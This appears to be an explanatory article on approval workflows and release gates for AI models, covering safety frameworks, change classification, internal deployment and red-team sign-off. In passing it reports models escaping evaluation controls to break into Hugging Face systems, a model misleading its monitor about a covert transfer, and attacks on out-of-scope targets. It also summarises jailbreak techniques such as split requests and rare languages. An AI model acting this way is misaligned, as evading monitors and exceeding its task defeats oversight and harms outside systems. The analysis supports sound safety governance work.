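# Approval Workflows and Release Gates for AI Models, Training Data and Model Weights

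## What a release gate is

A release gate is a point in the development of an AI model where a change must wait until named people have approved it based on stated evidence. Companies that build large models use gates before offering a new model to customers, making a major change to the data a model learns from, or publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download and run. The approvers can let the change through, attach conditions, delay it or refuse it. Product managers and software engineers used such gates for decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

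In this invented example, a company has just trained a new version of its assistant that writes much better code than the last. The product team proposes releasing it in March and freezes one exact version, with its safeguards and settings, as the release candidate. A release manager classifies the change as needing full review, because the model is new and its coding ability has improved sharply. Testers spend three weeks gathering evidence on how far the model could help someone break into a computer network, how often it invents facts, and how it treats a user in distress. One tester gets it to write a working attack tool by spreading the request over about a dozen innocent-looking messages. Engineers strengthen a filter, which makes this a new candidate, and the testers repeat every test that the filter could affect. The people responsible for each part of the review then record their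 approvals, called sign-offs. The safety lead accepts the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards. A lawyer accepts the data licences, and the head of support confirms that customers whose software depends on the old model have been notified. A senior executive reads the review file and makes the go/no-go decision, which in this case is a go with two conditions: only five per cent of customers get the model for the first fortnight, and they cannot yet use the feature that lets it run code by itself. During this staged rollout, engineers keep the old model ready for a rollback, a return to the previous version. Two months later, the same people compare the predictions in the file with what users and attackers actually did.

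### The parts of a gate

Any gate has five parts: a trigger, required evidence, a criterion, a person with authority and a record.

The trigger is the event that sends a change to review. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter on how the company's engineers vet new products, gives a broad trigger by defining a launch as "any new code that introduces an externally visible change to an ...". Few teams can argue that their change is too small to meet this definition. But staff may use a new AI model inside the company well before the public sees it, and a trigger limited to "externally visible" changes would miss this internal deployment.

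People easily confuse the evidence with the criterion. In a product development example from KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a short guide to managing innovation projects, the evidence might be a forecast of market growth, and the criterion that the forecast reach at least 6% a year. For an AI model, the evidence might be the results of a hacking test, and the criterion a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. A team that picks the pass mark after seeing the results can set it so that anything passes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) asks developers to set such thresholds in advance wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

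Authority means that an identifiable person or group can refuse approval and that the refusal is binding. Regulators often also require that the approver not be the person who made the change. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from the software delivery research programme DORA, calls this segregation of duties, meaning that no individual controls the process from end to end.

The record shows what the approvers saw, what they decided and which risks they accepted. NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards agency's playbook for AI risk, recommends that organisations formally decide whether development or deployment should proceed, and document the residual risks that they accept, transfer to someone else or barely reduce. (NIST is now revising the framework behind the playbook.) The record becomes useful after launch, when something has gone wrong and investigators want to know whether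 the approvers missed the danger or saw it and went ahead.

### Gates and advice

At some companies, safety staff, lawyers and sales managers give their views at a launch meeting, and then the product lead ships. Such a meeting may well improve the product, but it is not a gate, because nobody except the product lead could have stopped the release. IT departments have separate terms for advising on a change and authorising it. In *Change Enablement*, Metro State University's guide to changing its IT systems, a "change advisory board" may offer expertise on high-impact changes, while a "change authority" authorises them.

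A safety lead holds a release gate if their objection stops the launch until someone more senior overrules it on the record. If the launch goes ahead unless someone more senior steps in, the safety lead's role is advisory.

A board can also have a formal say over changes but rarely reject one. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed over a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Advisory boards were one of the key controls on major changes. They approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none that year. Major changes led to an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for changes in general. The FCA suspected that many boards acted more as "flight control", coordinating changes, than as quality assurance.

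The approval rate is limited evidence of how well a board works. Teams that know a board will read their plans may fix or drop the bad ones first. Participants in the FCA's workshops also pointed out that major changes are more complex to begin with. If a board never refuses anything, an outsider who sees only its decisions cannot tell whether it deters bad plans or approves plans without scrutinizing them.

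### Where the practice comes from

Robert Cooper developed the Stage-Gate method in the 1980s to manage new products. It divides the path from idea to launch into stages of work, with a decision point before each. Stage-Gate, the firm behind the method today, lists four possible decisions: go, kill, hold or recycle (send the project back for more work). An AI company's go/no-go decision works in much the same way. However, the six standard criteria are largely commercial: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, use of the company's strengths, and financial reward against risk. They don't include harm to other people, so an AI developer that uses the method has to add that criterion.

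Software companies had to work out how to review launches quickly. Google, which sometimes performed up to 70 launches a week, set up a team of Launch Coordination Engineers who audited new services and acted as gatekeepers, signing off on the launches they judged safe. Their *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers load tests, a security design review, "canaries" (small trials under live traffic) and staged rollouts. The list kept growing, until adding a question required a vice president's approval. Later guidelines required the team to justify each question, ideally with a previous launch disaster. Google also made a simpler path for common launches, such as opening a product in a new country, because the team had found that engineers sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, especially when they are short of time.

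IT change management contributed the sorting of changes into classes. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance for running IT services, defines a change broadly: staff make one whenever they add, alter or take away "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services", in the official wording that AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes. A committee that gave every such change the same scrutiny would do nothing else. ITIL therefore has three classes:

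- A standard change is routine and low in risk, and follows a documented procedure. It has approval in advance and needs no new assessment each time.
- A normal change needs its own assessment, authorisation and place in the schedule. The depth of the assessment rises with the risk.
- An emergency change has to go in as soon as possible, to resolve a major incident or apply a critical security patch. Staff speed up the assessment and do the full review afterwards.

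ITIL's fifth version keeps change enablement among its practices, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*. Change classes work only if people use them honestly. In the FCA's sample, emergency changes made up 3 to 5% of the total, yet some firms put almost 20% of their changes in that class. Metro State lists a high share of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning, and the FCA saw a link with ageing systems. About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. The lower rate may partly reflect how incidents were counted, since staff may already have had an incident open for the problem they were fixing.

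Software engineers disagree about whether approval boards are worth having. DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps* report found that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it reduced the share of changes that failed. Slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which carry more risk. DORA prefers review by colleagues, backed by automated tests, and would leave boards to coordinate teams and weigh business trade-offs. Correlations in the FCA's data support part of this view, since firms with smaller and more frequent releases had higher success rates. They also offer some support for governance, since firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents.

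DORA's advice depends on a team being able to detect a bad change quickly and correct it. This is possible for many changes to an AI service, but often not for a new model.

### What is different about AI models

Programmers write ordinary software to do a particular thing and then test whether it does. A large model instead acquires its abilities through training on an enormous body of text and other data. Developers then apply post-training, which is further training on selected examples and feedback that shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. They discover much of what it can do only afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Reviewers therefore have no complete list of dangerous abilities to check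 the model against, so testers have to search for them.

Part of the examination is red-teaming, in which dedicated people search for weaknesses and opportunities for misuse. Their results give only a lower bound on the model's abilities. Testers can prove that the model can write a working attack program by getting it to write one, but if they fail, the approver learns only that they failed with their particular instructions, tools and hours. Someone more patient might succeed. Recent gains in capability have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so a model can become more capable after it passes the gate. Models now also more commonly distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected.

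Tests can overstate a model's abilities as well as understate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often look more useful in tests than they prove to be in practice, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Both errors can occur with the same model, so a hacking test score alone does not establish that a model would help much in a real attack, or that it is harmless. An approver also needs to know how hard the testers tried and how closely the test resembled real conditions.

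A model's behaviour also depends on the safeguards and settings used with its weights. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer places before the user's messages, and editing it can change how the model treats every user. Classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and flag or block dangerous ones. Users can sometimes still obtain harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited tests in which sophisticated attackers bypassed safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. Developers respond by layering safeguards, so that one failure does not leave the model unprotected. Performance can also shift after deployment, which NIST calls drift. A release candidate has to include the safeguards and settings because approval of the weights with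 one system prompt and one set of classifiers is little evidence of how the same weights will behave with others.

Finally, a weight release can't be rolled back. Google faced a much milder version of this problem with Android. Its engineers could fix a bug in Gmail within hours or days by sending new code to people's browsers, but they couldn't do the same for software on people's phones, and had to rework their checklists with help from mobile specialists. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, or tighten a classifier, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so DORA's case for light approval is weakest for weight releases.

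### Safety frameworks

AI companies set out part of their release gates in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards and decisions they require. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more made the same commitment later.

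METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve companies with such policies. The best known policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42 have policies with similar names. Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 in the December report, and METR's index of current policies, *Published company policies*, has since listed version 3.1.

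Not every framework contains a release gate. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of the twelve, all except those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA. Only seven included an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. This is a serious omission in the other five, because a model's failure at a task during testing is weak evidence that it can't do the task. Most of the frameworks also concentrate on a few severe dangers, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model that gives bad medical advice or breaks a customer's software could stay below all of those thresholds, and the lawyers and support managers who sign off on a release would have to catch the problem.

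## Which changes need a full review

AI developers change prompts, filters and weights too often to give each change the weeks of work that a new model gets, so they first have to decide how much testing each one needs. A simple scheme sorts changes into three classes. The lowest class gets only automated tests. The middle class also gets a light review, in which one or two people run a few targeted checks. The highest class gets a full review, which requires new evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, followed by sign-offs and a go/no-go decision.

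If a release manager mistakenly puts a risky change in the lowest class, it skips every later gate, so no tester examines it and the safety lead can't refuse it. Investigators may later struggle to find the mistake because there is no review file. The release manager also has less evidence than anyone later in the process, because no tests have run yet. But sending every change to full review would tempt engineers to bypass the process, as happened at Google.

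A change needs a full review if the evidence from the last full review no longer applies. That evidence may not apply if the model has become more capable, if its safeguards have become weaker, or if the model is unchanged but has new users or new tools.

### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that open a new one. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report (a written case that the safeguards are good enough)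 deals with the resulting risks. Section 3.2 gives four examples:

- every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only staff use
- a significant change in the conditions under which people use an existing model, such as fine-tuning access, a weight release or major new features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
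- an incremental update, or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one), with an unexpectedly significant gain in capability

Changes to the conditions of use are on the list because they can undo a safeguard without changing the model OpenAI tested. For example, customers with fine-tuning access can train the model further on their own examples, which may remove its refusals.

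The rule on unexpected gains is harder to apply, because someone has to measure a gain before calling it significant. OpenAI promises to run automated tests before deploying any model the framework covers. But the framework covers an incremental update only once someone has reason to think it gained a lot, so a team that expects no gain could skip the test that would have revealed one.

A footnote makes this more likely for some models. If OpenAI has determined that a model is below the High threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run.) This presumption is sensible for quantised models, which seldom gain abilities, but weaker for fine-tuned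 ones, because developers often fine-tune a model to make it better at something. The presumption doesn't cover versions of a model that has already crossed the High threshold.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides. The group also reads the results of the automated tests, which have pass marks set in advance. It can conclude that the model has crossed no threshold and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies. A covered model can therefore get something close to a light review if its first results are reassuring.

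OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it plans to revise this framework. The announcement followed a security incident and early signs that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level, based on the existing framework's threshold.

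### Anthropic's reporting schedule

Anthropic has largely separated its main risk analysis from its launches. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each new model still gets a system card, but not its own Risk Report.

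Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between its regular reports when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The comparison covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research and high-stakes misalignment (the danger that a widely trusted AI system could sabotage the work it does). Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", so its staff have to judge each case.

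A scheduled analysis happens even if nobody notices a change, but a model could be in use for months before the next full report. Under OpenAI's triggers, the assessment comes before deployment, but only for changes that someone has recognised as important.

### Light-touch evaluations

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, says that the company "may from time to time" run smaller evaluations to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report, the document that records its risk assessment. OpenAI might do this when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These checks could catch an unexpected gain in capability before it causes harm, but the word "may" means that OpenAI does not have to run them.

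OpenAI makes a firmer promise about models subject to the EU's AI Act. If it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because of further post-training, riskier uses or serious incidents, it will reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate. It will also decide every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. The exemption for an imminent successor avoids duplicate work if the new model gets a full assessment and replaces the old one. But customers may keep using the old model for a long time, and its report will be out of date.

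### Six changes to one model

The invented company from the previous section gave its current model a full review in March. The model had crossed the company's capability threshold for hacking, so the company released it with classifiers that block requests for attack tools. The table sorts six later proposals into classes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a table like this, so the classes are based on the reasoning above.

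| Proposed change | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New base model, trained from scratch | Full | The March results describe a different model. Nobody yet knows what this one can do. |
| Small post-training update to make answers shorter | Light | Further training can have side effects on abilities and refusals. Testers repeat the automated tests and compare the results with those from March. |
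| New tools that let the model run code and browse the web | Full | The weights are the same, but a model that could only describe an attack could now try to carry one out. |
| System prompt edit to correct a product's name | None | The edit doesn't touch a safety instruction, and automated tests should catch an accidental effect. |
| New data source: an archive of laboratory protocols | Full | The archive could teach the model biology that it lacked in March. The data needs approval before training, and the resulting model needs its own review. |
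| Quantised version for cheaper use | Light | The original is above the hacking threshold, so the company can't presume that the copy is harmless. Testers check that it still refuses attack requests and that the classifiers still catch them. |

Small details would change some of these answers. If the prompt edit told the assistant to stop asking users why they wanted something, it would need at least a light review, because those questions may have been deterring attackers. If the hacking score rose sharply along with the shorter answers, the update would need a full review. The release manager should treat the first classification as provisional and decide in advance which results would change it. A lawyer may also need to classify the change separately. California, for example, has its own rules for a "substantially modified" frontier model.

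### When small changes add up

A company can sort every change correctly by its own rules and still end up with a model that nobody has fully reviewed. Suppose an update gets a full review only if it raises the model's hacking score by at least five points over the previous version. Ten updates that each add three points would raise the score by 30 without a full review. The company can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that passed a full review. The second update would then trigger a review, because its score would be six points above that version's.

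Anthropic's 2024 policy had a rule of this kind, which required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Version 3.4 has neither trigger. The regular Risk Reports partly serve the same purpose, because they cover every public model, however small the steps that led to it.

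However, the baseline for Anthropic's off-cycle analyses can move. Once the company has analysed a model's risks in a system card, later models are compared with that model too, so a series of modest improvements might never produce one that counts as "significantly more capable". Every step is still examined if each system card contains a real analysis, but if each mostly refers back to the one before, the last thorough examination may be several models old.

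Developers can also change a model between testing and launch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google DeepMind replied that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and that the model card summary didn't mention them. For the purposes of its safety framework, the company considered the earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro its last "new" flagship model. The changes may well have been harmless, but the company itself judged them minor, and readers of the summary had no way to know about them.

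A risky combination of changes is harder to catch than a rising test score. One team might let the assistant work unattended for a day, another might give it web access, and a third might loosen a classifier that was blocking too many harmless requests. Each team could pass a light review by showing that its own change was safe with everything else held constant. To catch the combination, a reviewer needs a list of everything that has changed since the last full review and the authority to call for a new one.

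### The gate before internal use

Internal deployment needs its own gate, because a model can do serious damage before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved, a research model, so no launch review would have covered it.

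Internal deployment also carries different risks from public release. Employees are less likely than anonymous customers to want help with a weapon, but they may connect the model to source code, internal messages and the systems that train its successors. The main concern is therefore what the model itself might do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment before a model with High cybersecurity capability is deployed internally at large scale. A model with High biological capability needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, although security controls apply earlier. Models at the Critical level need safeguards even during development. The company's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

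Anthropic's 30-day rule requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose misalignment or automated research risks well above those of the models it has already analysed in public. If staff start using such a model on March 1 and the company makes its determination on March 20, the analysis is due by April 19, seven weeks after staff started using the model. Anthropic also promises to discuss in its Risk Reports whether decisions to deploy such models between reports still seem reasonable. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, which may include internal ones, but the policy doesn't list tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

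OpenAI has since described a more definite gate in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Before staff can use the model outside its isolated research environment, testers check for particular failures, such as attempts to get around security restrictions, and replay past sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the model tends to behave in realistic work. They also test how easily people can monitor the model, for instance whether its written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. Staff then use it with the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that would apply to the public. The Safety Advisory Group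 may review the decision to move to the next stage, but the summary does not say that the group's approval is required.

In its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". OpenAI had told the institute that outside experts finished their safety tests only after many teams already had the model for normal work. Another company reported less stringent formal requirements for internal deployment than for external release. Under OpenAI's November document, the company's own tests now come before internal use, which addresses part of the criticism, but outside testing still belongs to the stage before public release.

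Developers may have good reason to let some staff use a model before the evidence is complete. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of one model exposed failures its existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it fixed them. This supports a small, closely monitored trial, not company-wide access. A developer could require a light review before the trial and a full one before broad internal use.

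The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so even a gate before the trial may come too late for some models. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, continuing to train a model would need a review, even if nobody planned to use the finished model.

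## Safety tests and red-team sign-off

In a full review, testers have to turn weeks of experiments into evidence that an approver can use. OpenAI presents this evidence in two documents. The Capabilities Report covers what the model could do for a determined attacker, and the Safeguards Report covers how well OpenAI's protections would stop one. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI publishes a summary in the system card. A recent example is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published when it released the model on September 3.

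### The Capabilities Report

OpenAI starts its safety testing with automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations". Each test measures a proxy, since nobody can safely check whether a model would help someone make a real biological weapon. OpenAI calls the pass mark an "indicative threshold" because reaching it only suggests that the model may have crossed a capability threshold.

A safety test is only useful if it brings out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. OpenAI aims to test with the highest settings, the best supporting software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, testers may also need to fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

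OpenAI based the thresholds for Astra's four tests for High biological capability on how well human experts did. Refusals complicate the scores, so OpenAI then calculated a cautious upper estimate by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
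| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but it exceeded the third only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Otherwise, better safety training would have made the model look less capable in biology. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be close to saturated, the point at which models score too well for a test to distinguish between them. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High in biology.

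The scores inform the decision but don't settle it. The Safety Advisory Group can make one of three findings on a Capabilities Report:

- The model has crossed a threshold, so the group recommends the matching safeguards.
- The model hasn't crossed one. The group can conclude this if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds.
- The evidence is insufficient, so the group asks for a deep dive.

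OpenAI studied Astra's hacking ability closely before classing it as Critical. In one evaluation, the company's security experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they told Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. An automated test might have recorded the first success without anyone noticing the missing protections.

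### The Safeguards Report

A Safeguards Report identifies the ways a model could cause severe harm in the proposed deployment and matches each with safeguards. It then gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, assesses the residual risk and describes any notable limitations of the evidence. OpenAI also chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and the level it must reach.

For Astra, OpenAI considered two main ways hacking could cause harm: a malicious user could get the model to build an attack, or the model could do something harmful that nobody had asked for. The company addresses the first with refusals, classifiers, account bans and a vetting programme for security researchers who need fuller access. It addresses the second mainly through the model's training, backed by a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation.

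Measuring efficacy requires at least two numbers, because a safeguard can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. An approver who saw only the refusal rates would not know that Astra also blocks more legitimate biology work than Sol did.

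The limitations can matter as much as the scores. Astra's monitor runs alongside the model and doesn't check each action in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't link the requests into one conversation or automatically pause that conversation. A customer's engineers would need to know this before letting Astra work unattended.

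Residual risk is the hardest part to measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, some developers have "begun exploring" structured methods for estimating residual risk from safeguard tests. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves its Safety Advisory Group to judge how much is sufficient.

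The group again has three possible findings. It can be confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment, ask for more tests of whether they work, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions, such as a release to fewer people. It also considers the marginal risk, based on what other companies' models already make possible and how well those companies protect them. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the danger. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

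### What a red-team sign-off should record

Red-teamers often look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Their sign-off should let a reader who wasn't there judge how much the result proves. Here is a record for the invented company's coding assistant.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Candidate 1, then candidate 2 after the fix. Both used system prompt 12. Candidate 2 has a new attack-tool classifier. |
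| Hours and access | Four testers, 240 hours in total. They could see which safeguard had blocked a request, but not the weights. |
| Attacks tried | 40 methods in 1,900 conversations, including role play, translation and split requests. |
| Successes | Finding 1: a request split over twelve messages produced a working attack tool. Finding 2: a request in a rare language produced a tool for a flaw that vendors fixed years ago. |
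| Fixes | Engineers retrained the classifier to read whole conversations instead of single messages. |
| Retests | Finding 1 failed in 300 new attempts on candidate 2, some by a tester who hadn't worked on the fix. Testers also repeated every test that the classifier could affect. |
| Open findings | Finding 2. The head of classifiers will add the language by April 30. |

Finding 1 blocks the launch until the retest, because it opens a route to serious harm that the Safeguards Report had treated as closed, and no other safeguard covers it. The company can accept finding 2 for a while, since the tool is nearly useless against an up-to-date system. But acceptance needs a named owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as switching off that language. Without these, an accepted finding can stay open through several releases until everyone assumes someone else has dealt with it.

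OpenAI accepted a more serious open finding when it launched Astra. The company's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning gave them less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested it was more likely to respect security restrictions. The company wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It didn't give the limit or set a deadline for reversing the decline, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether a later model breaks this promise.

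The record should also include the definition of a successful attack. Four private red-teaming firms tested Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI reported that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. An attack had to obtain behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block and leave the model able to do the task well. An attack that got past the safeguards but left Astra unable to write a good exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) might not have counted. OpenAI's account of the firms' work omits the hours spent and the number of attempts, so readers can't judge how hard this result was to achieve. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got help with exploits. The company added protections and was still testing them against new attacks when it published the card.

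### How much a clean result proves

In the invented company's retest, all 300 attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 failed attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%.

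An upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate may be too high for a dangerous capability, because at that rate someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, testers would need to make 300,000 attempts without a success, far more than people could make by hand.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. Its monitor gave no response the highest severity rating, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about one such action per 18,000 tasks. If staff gave Astra a million such tasks a day, there could be up to 55 of these actions daily, even if the monitor never missed one. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't establish that.

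If a test finds a few successes, the upper bound is higher than 3/n. In one experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 2 of 500 runs. The observed rate was 0.4%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.3%.

These bounds assume that future attempts will resemble the tested ones and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Attackers break both assumptions. They read each refusal, change what seems to have triggered it and try again. Once they find a method that works, they use it repeatedly and may share it, so the success rate can jump from almost zero to almost one in an afternoon. The bounds can also mislead if testers try 300 variations of the same trick, which may be little more informative than trying it once.

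GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how much the choice of requests can affect a safety score. Without the extra safeguards applied to customers' requests, the model responded safely to 94% of severe biology requests in one of OpenAI's tests. In another test, which used prompts that automated attackers had written to get past earlier GPT models, Sol refused only 10% of the severe biology requests. Astra scored above 98% on both tests, but the focus on GPT models made the second test harder for Sol than for Astra.

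A better test gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the model as safe only if it resists them all. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks, did something similar for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A success rate over several attempts is more useful to an approver than a rate per attempt, because real attackers rarely stop after one.

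### Safeguards with the same blind spot

Developers often justify residual risk by pointing to several layers of safeguards. Suppose a company has three checks that each catch 80% of faults. If the checks fail independently, a fault gets past all three only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they tend to miss the same faults, the three together may miss nearly 20%, almost as many as one check alone.

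Even a partial overlap in what the checks miss removes most of the benefit of combining them. If 10% of faults are invisible to all three checks, and each check misses another 10% at random, the three together miss about 10.1% of faults. That is over twelve times the rate calculated by assuming the checks are independent. A fourth check with the same blind spot would barely change this figure.

AI safeguards can easily miss the same dangers, because the same company may build them from similar models, with similar training data and the same list of dangerous topics. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two. This should help, although separate training can't reveal a danger missing from both sets of examples.

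In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a single misleading explanation got past a monitor that could read both the model's reasoning and its actions. Testers secretly instructed the model, Astra, to send work to an unmonitored system while it did a legitimate coding job. Astra presented the change as a small, permitted test, and the monitor didn't find this suspicious enough to flag. Such failures were rare for monitors that could see everything, but the example shows that two sources of evidence aren't independent if the same model produces both.

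The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show engineers which safeguard to repair, while combined tests can reveal weaknesses that appear only when safeguards interact. Combined testing also avoids having to assume that safeguards fail independently. Testers can send the same attacks through the whole system and count how many get past every safeguard. If the combined miss rate is much higher than the product of the separate miss rates, the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks.

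### Recurring weaknesses in the evidence

The tested model often differs slightly from the one customers get, because engineers keep improving it during testing. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested a "near-final" version of Astra. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents and found a similar caveat in the system card for OpenAI's earlier o1 model, where OpenAI warned that final settings and system prompts could change the model's performance. A small difference may not matter for a capability test, but it can matter a great deal for safeguards, because changing one classifier can enable or block a jailbreak.

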